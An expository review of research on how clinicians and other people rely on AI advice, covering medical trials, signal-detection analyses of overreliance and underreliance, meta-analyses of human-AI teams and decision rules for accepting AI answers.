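In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a trial that began four days after the 2025 study ended and was designed mainly to measure patient outcomes. It included 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, 52 of whom had AI Consult. The researchers followed patients for 14 days and counted treatment failures, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

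Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585.

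The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was an ambitious target for a tool that clinicians could ignore. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Many officers in the control group had probably used AI Consult before, in 2024 or in the study that had just ended, and may have kept some of what they learned.

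AI Consult improved the records. Expert reviewers were more likely to consider the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate in the AI group, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. But the software let clinicians copy GPT-4o's suggestions into their notes, so the reviewers may partly have been grading GPT-4o's writing. The trial found no clear difference in the use of antibiotics for fever or in the treatment of high blood pressure.

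The same reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and what clinicians did about them.

| | Number of 1,000 red alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice mostly or definitely appropriate | 918 |
| Advice neutral | 40 |
| Advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 42 |
| Clinician followed it fully | 195 |
| Clinician followed it partly | 573 |
| Clinician did not follow it | 232 |
| Reviewers judged the clinician's response unjustified | 716 |

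The advice was neutral or worse in only 82 alerts, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to advice the reviewers approved of. Most of the errors were therefore underreliance. In at least 484 of the unjustified responses, the clinician had partly or fully followed the advice, so outright rejection was not the main problem. For instance, a clinician might drop an unnecessary antibiotic but not order the test recommended in the same alert.

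The reviewers may have judged clinicians too harshly because they worked from records. A clinician who had met the patient might have known that the patient could not afford another test, and patients paid in cash for about 44% of visits in the 2025 study. Still, unrecorded reasons seem unlikely to explain all 634 cases.

The trial added no incentives or enforcement to encourage clinicians to use AI Consult. Its results therefore show the tool's effect when clinicians are free to ignore it. The trial did not test whether outcomes would improve with the coaching and tracking that Penda had used in March.

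### Certified software that saved time

With some medical AI, overreliance is more common than underreliance. In the ALLIANCE trial, Johannes Knitza of Philipps-Universität Marburg and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model system certified for medical use in the European Union. It made physicians much faster but no more accurate, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), and the researchers described "substantial" overreliance and little underreliance.

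ALLIANCE tested 82 physicians on written cases rather than live patients. The physicians worked at seven hospitals in Germany and Norway, and about a quarter were rheumatologists. They diagnosed three rare conditions taken from published case reports, first unaided and then with help. One group used Prof. Valmed, and the other could use anything except a language model, according to Syfrah's copy of the registry entry.

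| | Prof. Valmed | Other resources |
|---|---|---|
| Right first choice, before help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Right first choice, after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Right diagnosis among three choices, after help | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports first-choice percentages that fit groups of 42 and 40 physicians. If those were the groups, each group went from 28 right answers to 42. With so few cases, the trial could have missed a difference of 10 points in either direction.

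Prof. Valmed alone also put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, so physicians who simply copied it would have scored the same as the AI group. This fits the finding of overreliance but does not prove it. The cases also made this finding likely, because the AI was wrong in two thirds of them, which gave physicians many chances to accept a wrong answer and few to reject a right one. Since physicians started with the right answer in only 22% of cases, many who accepted wrong advice had probably been wrong already.

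Physicians who used Prof. Valmed made about as many mistakes per case as those who searched for twice as long. They were overconfident, with an average confidence of 57% after using the software, but confidence did not differ significantly between the groups. Yesil Science argues that the software only speeds up confident mistakes, but the saved time could be worth having in a busy clinic.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reported a better result on similar tasks. Students with ChatGPT-4o got 77.5% of their first-choice diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for students without it. The students without it did about as well as the physicians without Prof. Valmed, so inexperience alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies. The choice of cases and of AI may matter more.

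### What live studies can observe

Written cases leave out much of the time pressure of a clinic. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial had about nine minutes per case, all of which they could spend thinking and writing. The median Penda visit lasted 11 minutes, in which the clinician also had to question and examine the patient. Penda also found that clinicians were uncomfortable reversing a plan they had already explained to the patient, an obstacle that vignettes don't present. Clinicians may also worry about liability for ignoring advice.

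Alert fatigue takes time to develop. A physician in a typical vignette trial sees about six cases, while the median Penda clinician with AI Consult contributed 395 visits in eleven weeks. Only a study that long could have shown clinicians ignoring alerts at first and changing their habits later.

Live records can also capture a natural first answer, because clinicians enter a diagnosis before the AI comments on it. But these records don't include a known right answer. When two physicians graded the same Penda visit, they agreed on whether it contained a diagnostic error only modestly more often than chance. RAIR and RSR calculated from such judgments would be uncertain even with thousands of visits. With vignettes, researchers can set the right answer in advance and include a wrong recommendation without endangering anyone.

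Most primary care patients recover whether or not the clinician makes a mistake, so patient outcomes do not solve this problem. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits, yet only about 4% of the patients reached by phone were not feeling better after eight days. A Nairobi clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. Such serious cases matter enormously to the families, but they are rare, and a few of them might not make a detectable difference in a trial of 9,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on hospitalizations and deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

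## Whether the two errors are one failure

The table compares the main studies. An error is "inferred" if it fits the results but the researchers could not observe it separately.

| Study | Better alone | First answers recorded | Error measured | Error only inferred | Tried against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants, brand case | Consultants | No | Overreliance, compared with a group without AI | Underreliance, from heavy editing on the shoe assignment | Prompting overview with a warning: no benefit, possibly harm |
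| Physicians with ordinary GPT-4 | GPT-4 | No | Neither | Underreliance | Nothing |
| Physicians with redesigned GPT-4 | GPT-4 | In one of two groups | Neither | Some remaining underreliance | New system prompt: scores 7 to 10 points above no AI |
| Physicians given planted errors | Not reported | No | Neither | Overreliance, mixed with the loss of right advice | Rating on each recommendation: 7.6 points higher |
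| Dermatologists with CORA | CORA | Yes | Both | Effect of citations on both errors | Cited sources: no comparison without them |
| Radiologists with CheXpert | The AI, against most of them | For some of them | Neither | Too little weight on the AI, and double counting | Payment for accuracy: no significant effect |
| Clinicians at Penda Health | Unknown | Yes, in the patient's record | Underreliance, as reviewers judged it | Overreliance on harmful advice | Coaching and tracking: unresolved red alerts about halved |

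Only the dermatology study measured both errors in the same people. In the other studies, the error that showed up depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. GPT-4 got the brand case wrong, so consultants had little to gain by following it. It scored 92% on the six vignettes that Goh and colleagues used, so physicians had few chances to be misled. The same habits could therefore have looked like overreliance in the consulting experiment and underreliance in the medical one.

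Both errors may therefore be a single failure of calibration, in which people's trust does not match what the AI can do. Whether they are depends on what exactly is mismatched.

### Discrimination and threshold

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out faint signals, such as a quiet tone in noise. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI advice. Suppose a person adopts any advice that seems convincing enough. Right advice seems more convincing on average, but some wrong advice seems more convincing than some right advice. Discrimination is how much more convincing right advice seems than wrong advice on average, and the acceptance threshold is how convincing advice must seem for the person to adopt it.

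Two rates are enough to estimate both. H is RAIR, the share of right advice that people adopt after a wrong first answer. F is 1 − RSR, the share of wrong advice they adopt after a right one. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ is discrimination and c is the threshold. The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone with a d′ of 0 adopts right and wrong advice equally often. A negative c means that the person accepts advice easily, and a positive c means that they are hard to persuade.

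The deferential and sceptical users in the earlier invented example are equally good at telling right advice from wrong. The deferential user adopts 90% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice, while the sceptical user adopts 30% and 10%. Both have a d′ of 0.76. They differ only in their thresholds, which are −0.9 and +0.9.

| Threshold | RAIR and RSR when d′ = 0.76 | RAIR and RSR when d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
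| Low (c = −0.9) | 90% and 30% | 97% and 54% |
| Middle (c = 0) | 65% and 65% | 84% and 84% |
| High (c = +0.9) | 30% and 90% | 54% and 97% |

Raising the threshold for relying on an AI reduces overreliance but increases underreliance, and lowering it does the opposite. Only better discrimination between correct and incorrect AI answers can reduce both.

One version of the calibration claim explains both errors by the threshold for accepting an AI's answer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, treats overreliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. This fits someone who mostly makes one of the two errors, but not someone with a middling threshold who is poor at telling good answers from bad ones. That person makes both errors, and trusting the AI more or less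 would reduce one only by increasing the other. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes between the loss from following an AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell cases apart.

One person can also make both errors by keeping the same threshold on both sides of the competence boundary. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) describes older studies in which people adjusted their thresholds too little for how common a signal was and how serious each kind of mistake would be. The tasks included industrial inspection and reading dental images.

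### The dermatologists' two thresholds

Chanda and colleagues published enough counts to estimate discrimination and threshold for the dermatologists in their study. They did not make these estimates themselves, and the calculation is only an illustration.

| | Adopted right advice | Adopted wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A source seemed supportive | 77% | 65% | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| No source seemed supportive | 34% | 8% | 1.0 | +0.9 |
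| All disagreements | 64% | 35% | 0.7 | 0.0 |

As a group, the dermatologists had a threshold for accepting CORA's advice that was almost exactly in the middle, yet they often accepted wrong advice and often rejected correct advice. Telling them to trust CORA more would have raised their accuracy, since it was right in most disagreements, but it would also have led them to abandon more of their own correct answers.

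However, the threshold was far lower when a source seemed supportive, and a rough calculation suggests that chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. The difference in discrimination is much less certain. With so few decisions, d′ could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9 when a source seemed supportive, and from 0.2 to 1.8 when none did. The safer reading is that dermatologists became readier to accept CORA's answer when a source seemed supportive, with little evidence that they also became worse at judging it.

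Moving the threshold in response to sources was partly sensible. If the dermatologists had switched to CORA's answer exactly when a source seemed to support it, they would have been right in 146 of the 219 disagreements, slightly more than the 141 they actually got right. Their other reasons for overruling their own reading of the sources didn't help them overall.

These estimates have another weakness besides the small numbers. The rates for right and wrong advice come from different questions, so d′ would look high if CORA's mistakes happened to be unusually easy for a dermatologist to spot.

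The other weakness affects any d′ estimated from RAIR and RSR, because H covers cases where the person was wrong at first and F covers cases where the person was right. People are often less sure of their wrong answers, so a dermatologist who switched whenever they felt unsure, without reading CORA's sources, could have a fairly high d′. Knowing when to doubt oneself is useful, but it is more a knowledge of one's own limits than an ability to evaluate the AI, and a better interface for checking sources might not improve it.

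### Two datasets that need different remedies

Berger and colleagues estimated discrimination and threshold in ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Participants included dermatologists classifying skin lesions, doctors looking for lesions in colonoscopies, and members of the public judging news headlines, deepfake videos or the risk that an offender would be rearrested. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its advice in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. These averages convert roughly to a d′ of 0.4 and a threshold of +0.6. Berger and colleagues conclude that people both discriminate too poorly and take too little advice.

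The balance between the two problems varied widely between the datasets. In a dataset of hotel reviews, where the task was to tell real reviews from fake ones, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. They were close to guessing, so they had little basis for choosing which advice to reject. Accepting more of it would alone have improved their results considerably. In a dataset of book reviews, where the task was to say whether a review was positive or negative, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their threshold for accepting advice was already close to the middle, and only getting much better at telling good advice from bad would have helped.

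A campaign to make people trust AI more would have worked on the hotel reviews and failed on the book reviews. Explanations were not a general solution either. Berger and colleagues found no consistent rise in people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice across 16 conditions in which the AI explained itself.

They also tested a procedure without advice. A person and the AI answer independently, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. This was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

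Berger and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to advised people being poor at telling right advice from wrong. But their averages suggest that the person breaking the tie was hardly better. The tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right and 53% where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. The equivalent of the threshold for siding with the AI changed much more, from +0.6 for advised people to −0.3 for the tie-breaker. Most of the gain seems to have come from siding with the AI more often, which raised accuracy because the AI was right in about three of every five disagreements. Averages over ten datasets can distort d′, so this is only a rough check, but it does show that a procedure can raise accuracy substantially while accepting more than twice as much wrong advice.

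### Causes that need different remedies

Signal detection applies only once the user has an AI answer to accept or reject. Much of the underreliance in the studies happened earlier. Members of the public, for instance, often failed to get the language model to name a relevant condition that it would have named working alone. Changing the user's discrimination or threshold can't recover advice that the model never gave. Getting that advice requires a better question from the user, or a system that asks for missing details or reads the patient's record itself.

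Lack of time can have the same effect, as it did at Penda when alerts came too late to act on. Faster software and writing notes during the visit address this problem, but teaching clinicians how accurate GPT-4o is does not.

Clinicians who skip a check they have time for have a discrimination problem that may be easier to fix than one caused by ignorance. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors in the Lahore trial. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that grew worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI instead suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and cited an electrical test of the muscles that was not in the case. A clinician who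 lacked the medical knowledge to choose between the two diseases could still notice the invented test by rereading the case.

Showing people the right place to look does not always help. In the experiment with a systematically biased AI, as Bihorac notes, the explanations showed clinicians which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used, but did little to restore their accuracy. A clinician still has to judge whether the evidence in those areas supports the prediction.

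Fear of blame would change a physician's threshold for accepting AI advice. A physician who expects harsher criticism for following a wrong AI than for making their own mistake has a reason to demand more convincing advice, however accurate the AI is. The threshold would fall if the physician expected more blame for ignoring an alert that later proved right. Clearer liability rules might change this behavior when evidence about accuracy would not. None of the main trials tested the idea properly, though Agarwal and colleagues ruled out one simple version of it among radiologists.

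The radiologists are also the hardest group to fit into the model, because they moved only part of the way towards the AI's prediction and counted the same evidence twice. They would need to learn how much it adds to what they already saw in the image, which is different from learning whether the AI is good.

### Distrust of AI as such

Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on algorithm aversion find it, most strongly among highly trained experts, including physicians. That figure does not measure how large the effect is. A physician who overrules an algorithm might also have overruled a colleague, so researchers need to compare responses to both before they can attribute the decision to a dislike of algorithms. If physicians simply disliked advice from a machine, the remedy for underreliance would be to persuade them that the machine is good.

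According to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), an October 2026 study made this comparison by randomly varying whether internal medicine faculty believed that consultation advice came from an AI or a human specialist. The faculty rated the advice equally highly and adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate. The earlier experiment in which physicians received wrong advice under either label also found similar effects.

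Members of the public may care more about the label. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a preregistered survey experiment, participants judged advice that supposedly came from a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The source had a statistically significant but small effect, accounting for roughly 3% of the variation in how credible they found the advice and 1% of the variation in whether they thought the person in the scenario should take it.

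The physician study makes distrust of AI an unlikely explanation for underreliance when the physician has finished advice to read. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, where doubts about the technology might stop someone from asking a full question. The equal adoption rates for AI and human advice could also both be too low. Physicians may be slow to change their minds whoever disagrees with them, in which case their underreliance on AI is part of an older problem with second opinions, and improving the AI's reputation would not solve it.

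### What reviews of many experiments add

The broadest evidence on human-AI combinations comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences in units of standard deviation (Hedges' g), where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

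| Comparison | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better partner alone. It fell short when the AI was the better partner and made gains when the human was. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision. A habit of keeping one's own answer would explain the shortfall but not the gains, which required people to accept some of the AI's right answers without accepting too many wrong ones.

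Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to rely on the AI. They point to an experiment that kept the interface and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same across different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with it.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose that people and the AI made mistakes independently, and that people changed their answer only when they disagreed with the AI and one of the two was right. On the hotel reviews, people would then have settled about 60% of those disagreements correctly, compared with 69% if they had always followed the AI. On the birds, they would have settled about 86% correctly, compared with 61% if they had always kept their own answer. No fixed habit could have produced the result for the birds, so those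 participants must have been able to tell, fairly often, which answer was right.

People who lack expertise have the most to gain from AI advice, though they may be the least able to judge it. They can still do better by following a good AI most of the time, but then the result depends mainly on the AI.

The 2024 review mostly covers older AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the data. They cover 1,955 results from 420 papers and find much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The intervals overlap with those of the older review, so there is no clear sign that human-AI combinations have become better or worse.

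Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a score for the AI alone. The other experiments can show that AI helped people but not whether people used it well. Comparing the combination with whichever partner scored higher alone is also slightly unfair, because luck probably raised that partner's score a little. Luck matters most when the two are nearly equal, and it is unlikely to explain a shortfall as large as the one the 2024 review found when the AI was better.

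In the 2024 review, explanations made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis people gained more over working alone when the AI explained its answer. That may reflect better explanations from newer models, or other differences between the experiments with explanations and those without. Vaccaro and colleagues treat such comparisons as exploratory. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the data the agents extracted may be wrong. In any case, people could gain over working alone by lowering their threshold and accepting more advice from an AI that is usually right.

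Medical reviews have fewer studies to draw on. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025 and could pool only two or three for any one outcome.

| Clinicians with a language model against clinicians alone | Studies | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis or interpretation: ratio of correct answers | 2 | 1.59 (0.08 to 32.74) |
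| Combined diagnosis and management scores | 2 | +4.88 points (0.65 to 9.12) |
| Time taken | 3 | +0.4 minutes (−4.18 to 4.97) |

The interval for accuracy includes both a near-total collapse and a thirtyfold improvement, so we can conclude almost nothing from it. The gain in combined scores is statistically significant, but Wang and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new setting could be anywhere from a 32-point loss to a 41-point gain. They also found that language models improved documentation quality while leaving factual errors at around 26% to 36%. In studies that also scored the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not consistently beat it.

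Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, reviewed a broader set of 52 studies of medical AI in clinical settings. They also found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians using AI rarely outperform the better of the two alone. Junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones. Experts may still be better at judging advice, because juniors start from a lower score and can gain a lot even if they accept advice rather indiscriminately.

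Liu and colleagues also found larger benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made their own judgment first. That fits the concern that people asked for a first answer become anchored to it. But this finding comes from comparing separate studies, which used different cases and AI systems. The redesigned GPT-4 trial compared the two orders directly and did not settle which is better.

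## What appropriate reliance would require

When a person and an AI disagree, the person should adopt the AI's answer if it is the likelier of the two to be right, given everything the person can see. This rule needs adjusting when one mistake costs more than the other, as is usual in medicine. Let q be the probability that the AI is right in a disagreement where exactly one of them is. The person should switch when

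q > W / (W + K)

where W is the cost of wrongly switching to the AI's answer and K is the cost of wrongly keeping one's own. If the two costs are equal, the person should switch whenever q is above 50%.

Suppose missing a brain bleed is nine times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan, and q is the probability that the AI is right in a given disagreement with the radiologist. If the AI flags a bleed that the radiologist does not see, the radiologist should order the scan whenever q is above 10%. If the radiologist sees a bleed and the AI does not, wrongly following the AI is the worse error, so the radiologist should drop the finding only when q is above 90%. General advice to trust this AI more, or less, can't be right for both situations.

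### The rule applied to the 100 cases

In the invented example with 100 cases on each side of the competence boundary, only one of the two, the person or the AI, is right in 25 cases inside the boundary and 45 outside it. The AI is right in 20 of those 25 cases (80%) and 5 of those 45 (11%). If wrongly switching to the AI's answer is as bad as wrongly keeping one's own, the person should therefore accept the AI's answer in every disagreement inside the boundary and in none outside it. Inside, this changes only if wrongly switching is more than four times as bad as wrongly keeping one's own answer. Outside, it changes only if wrongly keeping one's own answer is more than eight times as bad as wrongly switching.

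Someone who follows the rule inside the boundary will replace five right answers with wrong ones from the AI. A researcher counting outcomes would record five cases of overreliance, although the rule-follower could not have done better with what they knew.

Suppose the user cannot tell which side a case is on. If a share s of cases lies inside, then in every 100 cases only the AI is right in 20s + 5(1 − s), and only the person is right in 5s + 40(1 − s). These are equal when s is 0.7, so always accepting the AI's answer gives more correct answers than never accepting it only when more than 70% of cases lie inside.

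At exactly 70%, both habits score 75 out of 100. A user who always knew which side of the edge of the AI's competence a case fell on would score 85.5. A user relying on a cue that was right four times out of five would score 81.3, which is more than half of the possible gain. So the cue can be fairly crude, as long as its mistakes don't cluster in the cases where the AI's mistakes do the most damage.

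### Accepting too many answers or the wrong ones

A user can break the rule by accepting the AI's answers too often or too rarely, or by accepting the wrong ones. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman separate the losses from these two kinds of error. They imagine an ideal user who has the same information as the real one and always makes the better choice between the user's own answer and the AI's. Then they calculate the ideal user's score if forced to accept the AI's answers as often as the real user did. The drop in score is the loss from relying at the wrong rate. Any remaining difference between that lower score and the real user's is the loss from failing to tell which of the AI's answers to accept.

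The table applies this to the 70 disagreements in the invented example, for users who can tell, at most, which side a case is on.

| User | AI answers accepted | Right answers | Lost to the wrong rate | Lost to poor discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 25 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts 10 answers, all inside | 10 | 51 | 9 | 0 |
| Accepts 25 answers at random | 25 | 38 | 0 | 22 |

The random user accepts exactly the ideal number of answers and still does worse than someone who accepts none, who would get 45 right. This is awkward for the method, which attributes the whole loss to discrimination. Until this user learns to tell the sides apart, the best remedy is to stop accepting the AI's answers, which is a change in the acceptance rate.

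Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Participants accepted the AI's answers more often than an ideal user would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong answers to accept, so lowering everyone's trust would have barely improved it.

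In an experiment with hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have done only slightly better than someone who always copied it. Complementarity was therefore almost impossible, so its absence is weak evidence of how well the participants judged the advice. Guo and colleagues may have overstated the ideal user's performance in their main estimates, because they assumed a user could have known every pattern in the data. A more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

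### What confidence alone cannot guarantee

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that appropriate reliance requires more than the person and the AI both being calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the cases they put at 70% turn out positive.

Peng and colleagues consider every fixed rule that turns two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or following the most confident party. They call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate party, whatever the cases. They prove that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same party, unless another party is completely certain.

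An invented set of 200 patients shows how this can happen.

| Patients | Person's probability | AI's probability | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 90 | 40% | 40% | 40 |

The person and the AI are both calibrated. Each gives 100 patients a 90% chance of having the disease, and 90 of them have it. Each gives the other 100 a 40% chance, and 40 of them have it. Either one, working alone and calling anything above 50% positive, would get 150 patients right. Following whoever is more confident gets only 140 right, because the more confident party is wrong in all 20 disagreements. Averaging the two estimates also gets 140 right, because the average in those 20 cases is 65%, which still counts as positive.

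A prediction of 90% no longer means a 90% chance once we know that the other party said 40%. A hospital with records of past cases would see that the patients the two parties disagreed about were always healthy. It could call them all negative and get 160 right, more than either party alone. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on confidence alone, but people and AI may still do better together. It doesn't estimate how often a sensible rule would fail in practice, or account for what a physician learns from reading the AI's reasons.

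Peng and colleagues identify two ways around the problem. One is for the person's and the AI's errors to be independent, which nobody can assume when both predictions are based on the same X-ray. The other is to have data on how the two sets of predictions jointly relate to the truth.

The exception for certainty also suggests a modest division of labor, in which one party decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. For example, a pharmacist can reject an AI's recommendation of a drug the patient is allergic to without weighing probabilities. But the guarantee holds only if the overriding party is right every time they are certain, which is a much stricter condition than feeling strongly certain.

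### Confidence, records and a first answer

To use the rule, a person needs at least a rough estimate of q for the case in front of them. A confidence rating on each recommendation can supply part of this estimate. The traffic-light ratings in the Lahore trial raised physicians' scores, though the trial used planted errors.

The physician's own probability estimate matters just as much. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared 553 clinicians' estimates of how likely a disease was, before and after a test result, with those of GPT-4 and o1-preview, a later OpenAI model. The clinicians' estimates varied far more than the models' did. Two physicians who start from different probabilities could therefore reach opposite decisions after reading the same confidence rating.

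Records of past disagreements would give a firmer value for q. For each case, a clinic needs the clinician's first answer, the AI's answer and, eventually, the correct answer. If the AI turned out to be right in 20 of 25 disagreements over one kind of case, the 95% interval for q would be about 61% to 91%. That is high enough to justify accepting its answers when wrongly accepting one would do as much harm as wrongly rejecting one. But a clinician who wanted separate values for rashes, chest pain and fevers would need years to collect them, and many patients recover before anyone finds out who was right. Hospitals could pool records across clinicians, so that each physician wouldn't have to learn from outcomes unaided, which the doctors in Vinas and colleagues' experiment did badly.

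A good reason to ask physicians for an answer before they see the AI's, at least in a sample of cases, is that disagreements between the two can't be recorded otherwise. It remains unsettled whether physicians decide better when they answer before or after seeing the AI. The AI should also commit to an answer before it sees the physician's, since GPT-4o often dropped the right diagnosis after reading a poor list of diagnoses.

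### When the model changes

Such records go out of date when a hospital installs a new model. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with GPT-4 on 70 published diagnostic puzzles. The newer model named the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 88.6% of cases, against 72.9% for GPT-4. It did better on 17 cases, the same on 48 and worse on 5. Some of those five may be due to chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently when asked again, but a model that is better on average can still do worse on some cases.

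The improvement was also uneven across tasks. On the management vignettes from Goh and colleagues' second trial, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, more than twice GPT-4's. A physician who had correctly learned that GPT-4 was little better than a colleague at planning treatment, and assumed the same of o1-preview, would have turned down much good advice. On the six diagnostic vignettes from the first trial, o1-preview scored 97% and GPT-4 scored 92%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues also found no significant improvement in naming diagnoses too dangerous to miss.

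General test scores are a poor substitute for retesting. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) surveys medical benchmarks, including one that tested 31 language models on real questions from primary care doctors to specialists. The models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and a model's safety was only moderately related to its scores on tests of medical knowledge. A hospital would learn more by running the new model on its own past cases, especially those where its clinicians and the old model disagreed.

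In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper on evaluating generative AI medical devices much as physicians are evaluated, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). The analogy is imperfect because a model's abilities can change with an update, while a physician's seldom change suddenly.

### Giving the case to the person or the AI

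With all of this, a busy clinician still has to choose correctly in each disagreement with the AI. A hospital could instead send whole categories of cases to the AI and the rest to people. If 70% of cases lay inside the boundary and the hospital knew which, this would produce the 85.5 points calculated above without anyone weighing advice. The hospital would get wrong the few cases inside the boundary where only the person is right. Agarwal and colleagues favored this kind of assignment for chest X-rays because radiologists were poor at combining the AI's prediction with their own reading.

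A much broader proposal appeared in *JAMA* in August 2026. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, with or without AI, in five areas:

- gathering relevant information from patients
- working out possible diagnoses
- choosing diagnostic tests
- prescribing treatment according to guidelines
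- managing chronic disease

They expect AI to be ready to do some of this work on its own by 2030. They also argue that physicians who supervise a better AI to correct its errors will probably make its results worse.

The arithmetic supports them when the AI is far enough ahead. Suppose a better model raises the AI's score inside the boundary from 90 to 96, so that only the AI is right in 22 cases and only the physician is right in 1. A physician who checks the AI's answers can improve on them in that 1 case but can make the result worse in the other 22. Even a physician who always keeps their own answer in the 1 case has to accept the AI's answer in at least 21 of the 22 to match its score. One who responded to advice as the dermatologists did to CORA would lower the score from 96 to about 89. With the AI this far ahead, supervision is likely to help only if the physician overrides nothing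 but obvious mistakes.

It is harder to say how much of medicine is like this. The best evidence from real records comes from Brodeur and colleagues, who compared OpenAI's o1 model with two attending physicians on 76 emergency patients in Boston. The model and the physicians each read the text of the record at three stages and listed up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists and could seldom tell which came from the AI.

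| Exact or very close diagnosis listed | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

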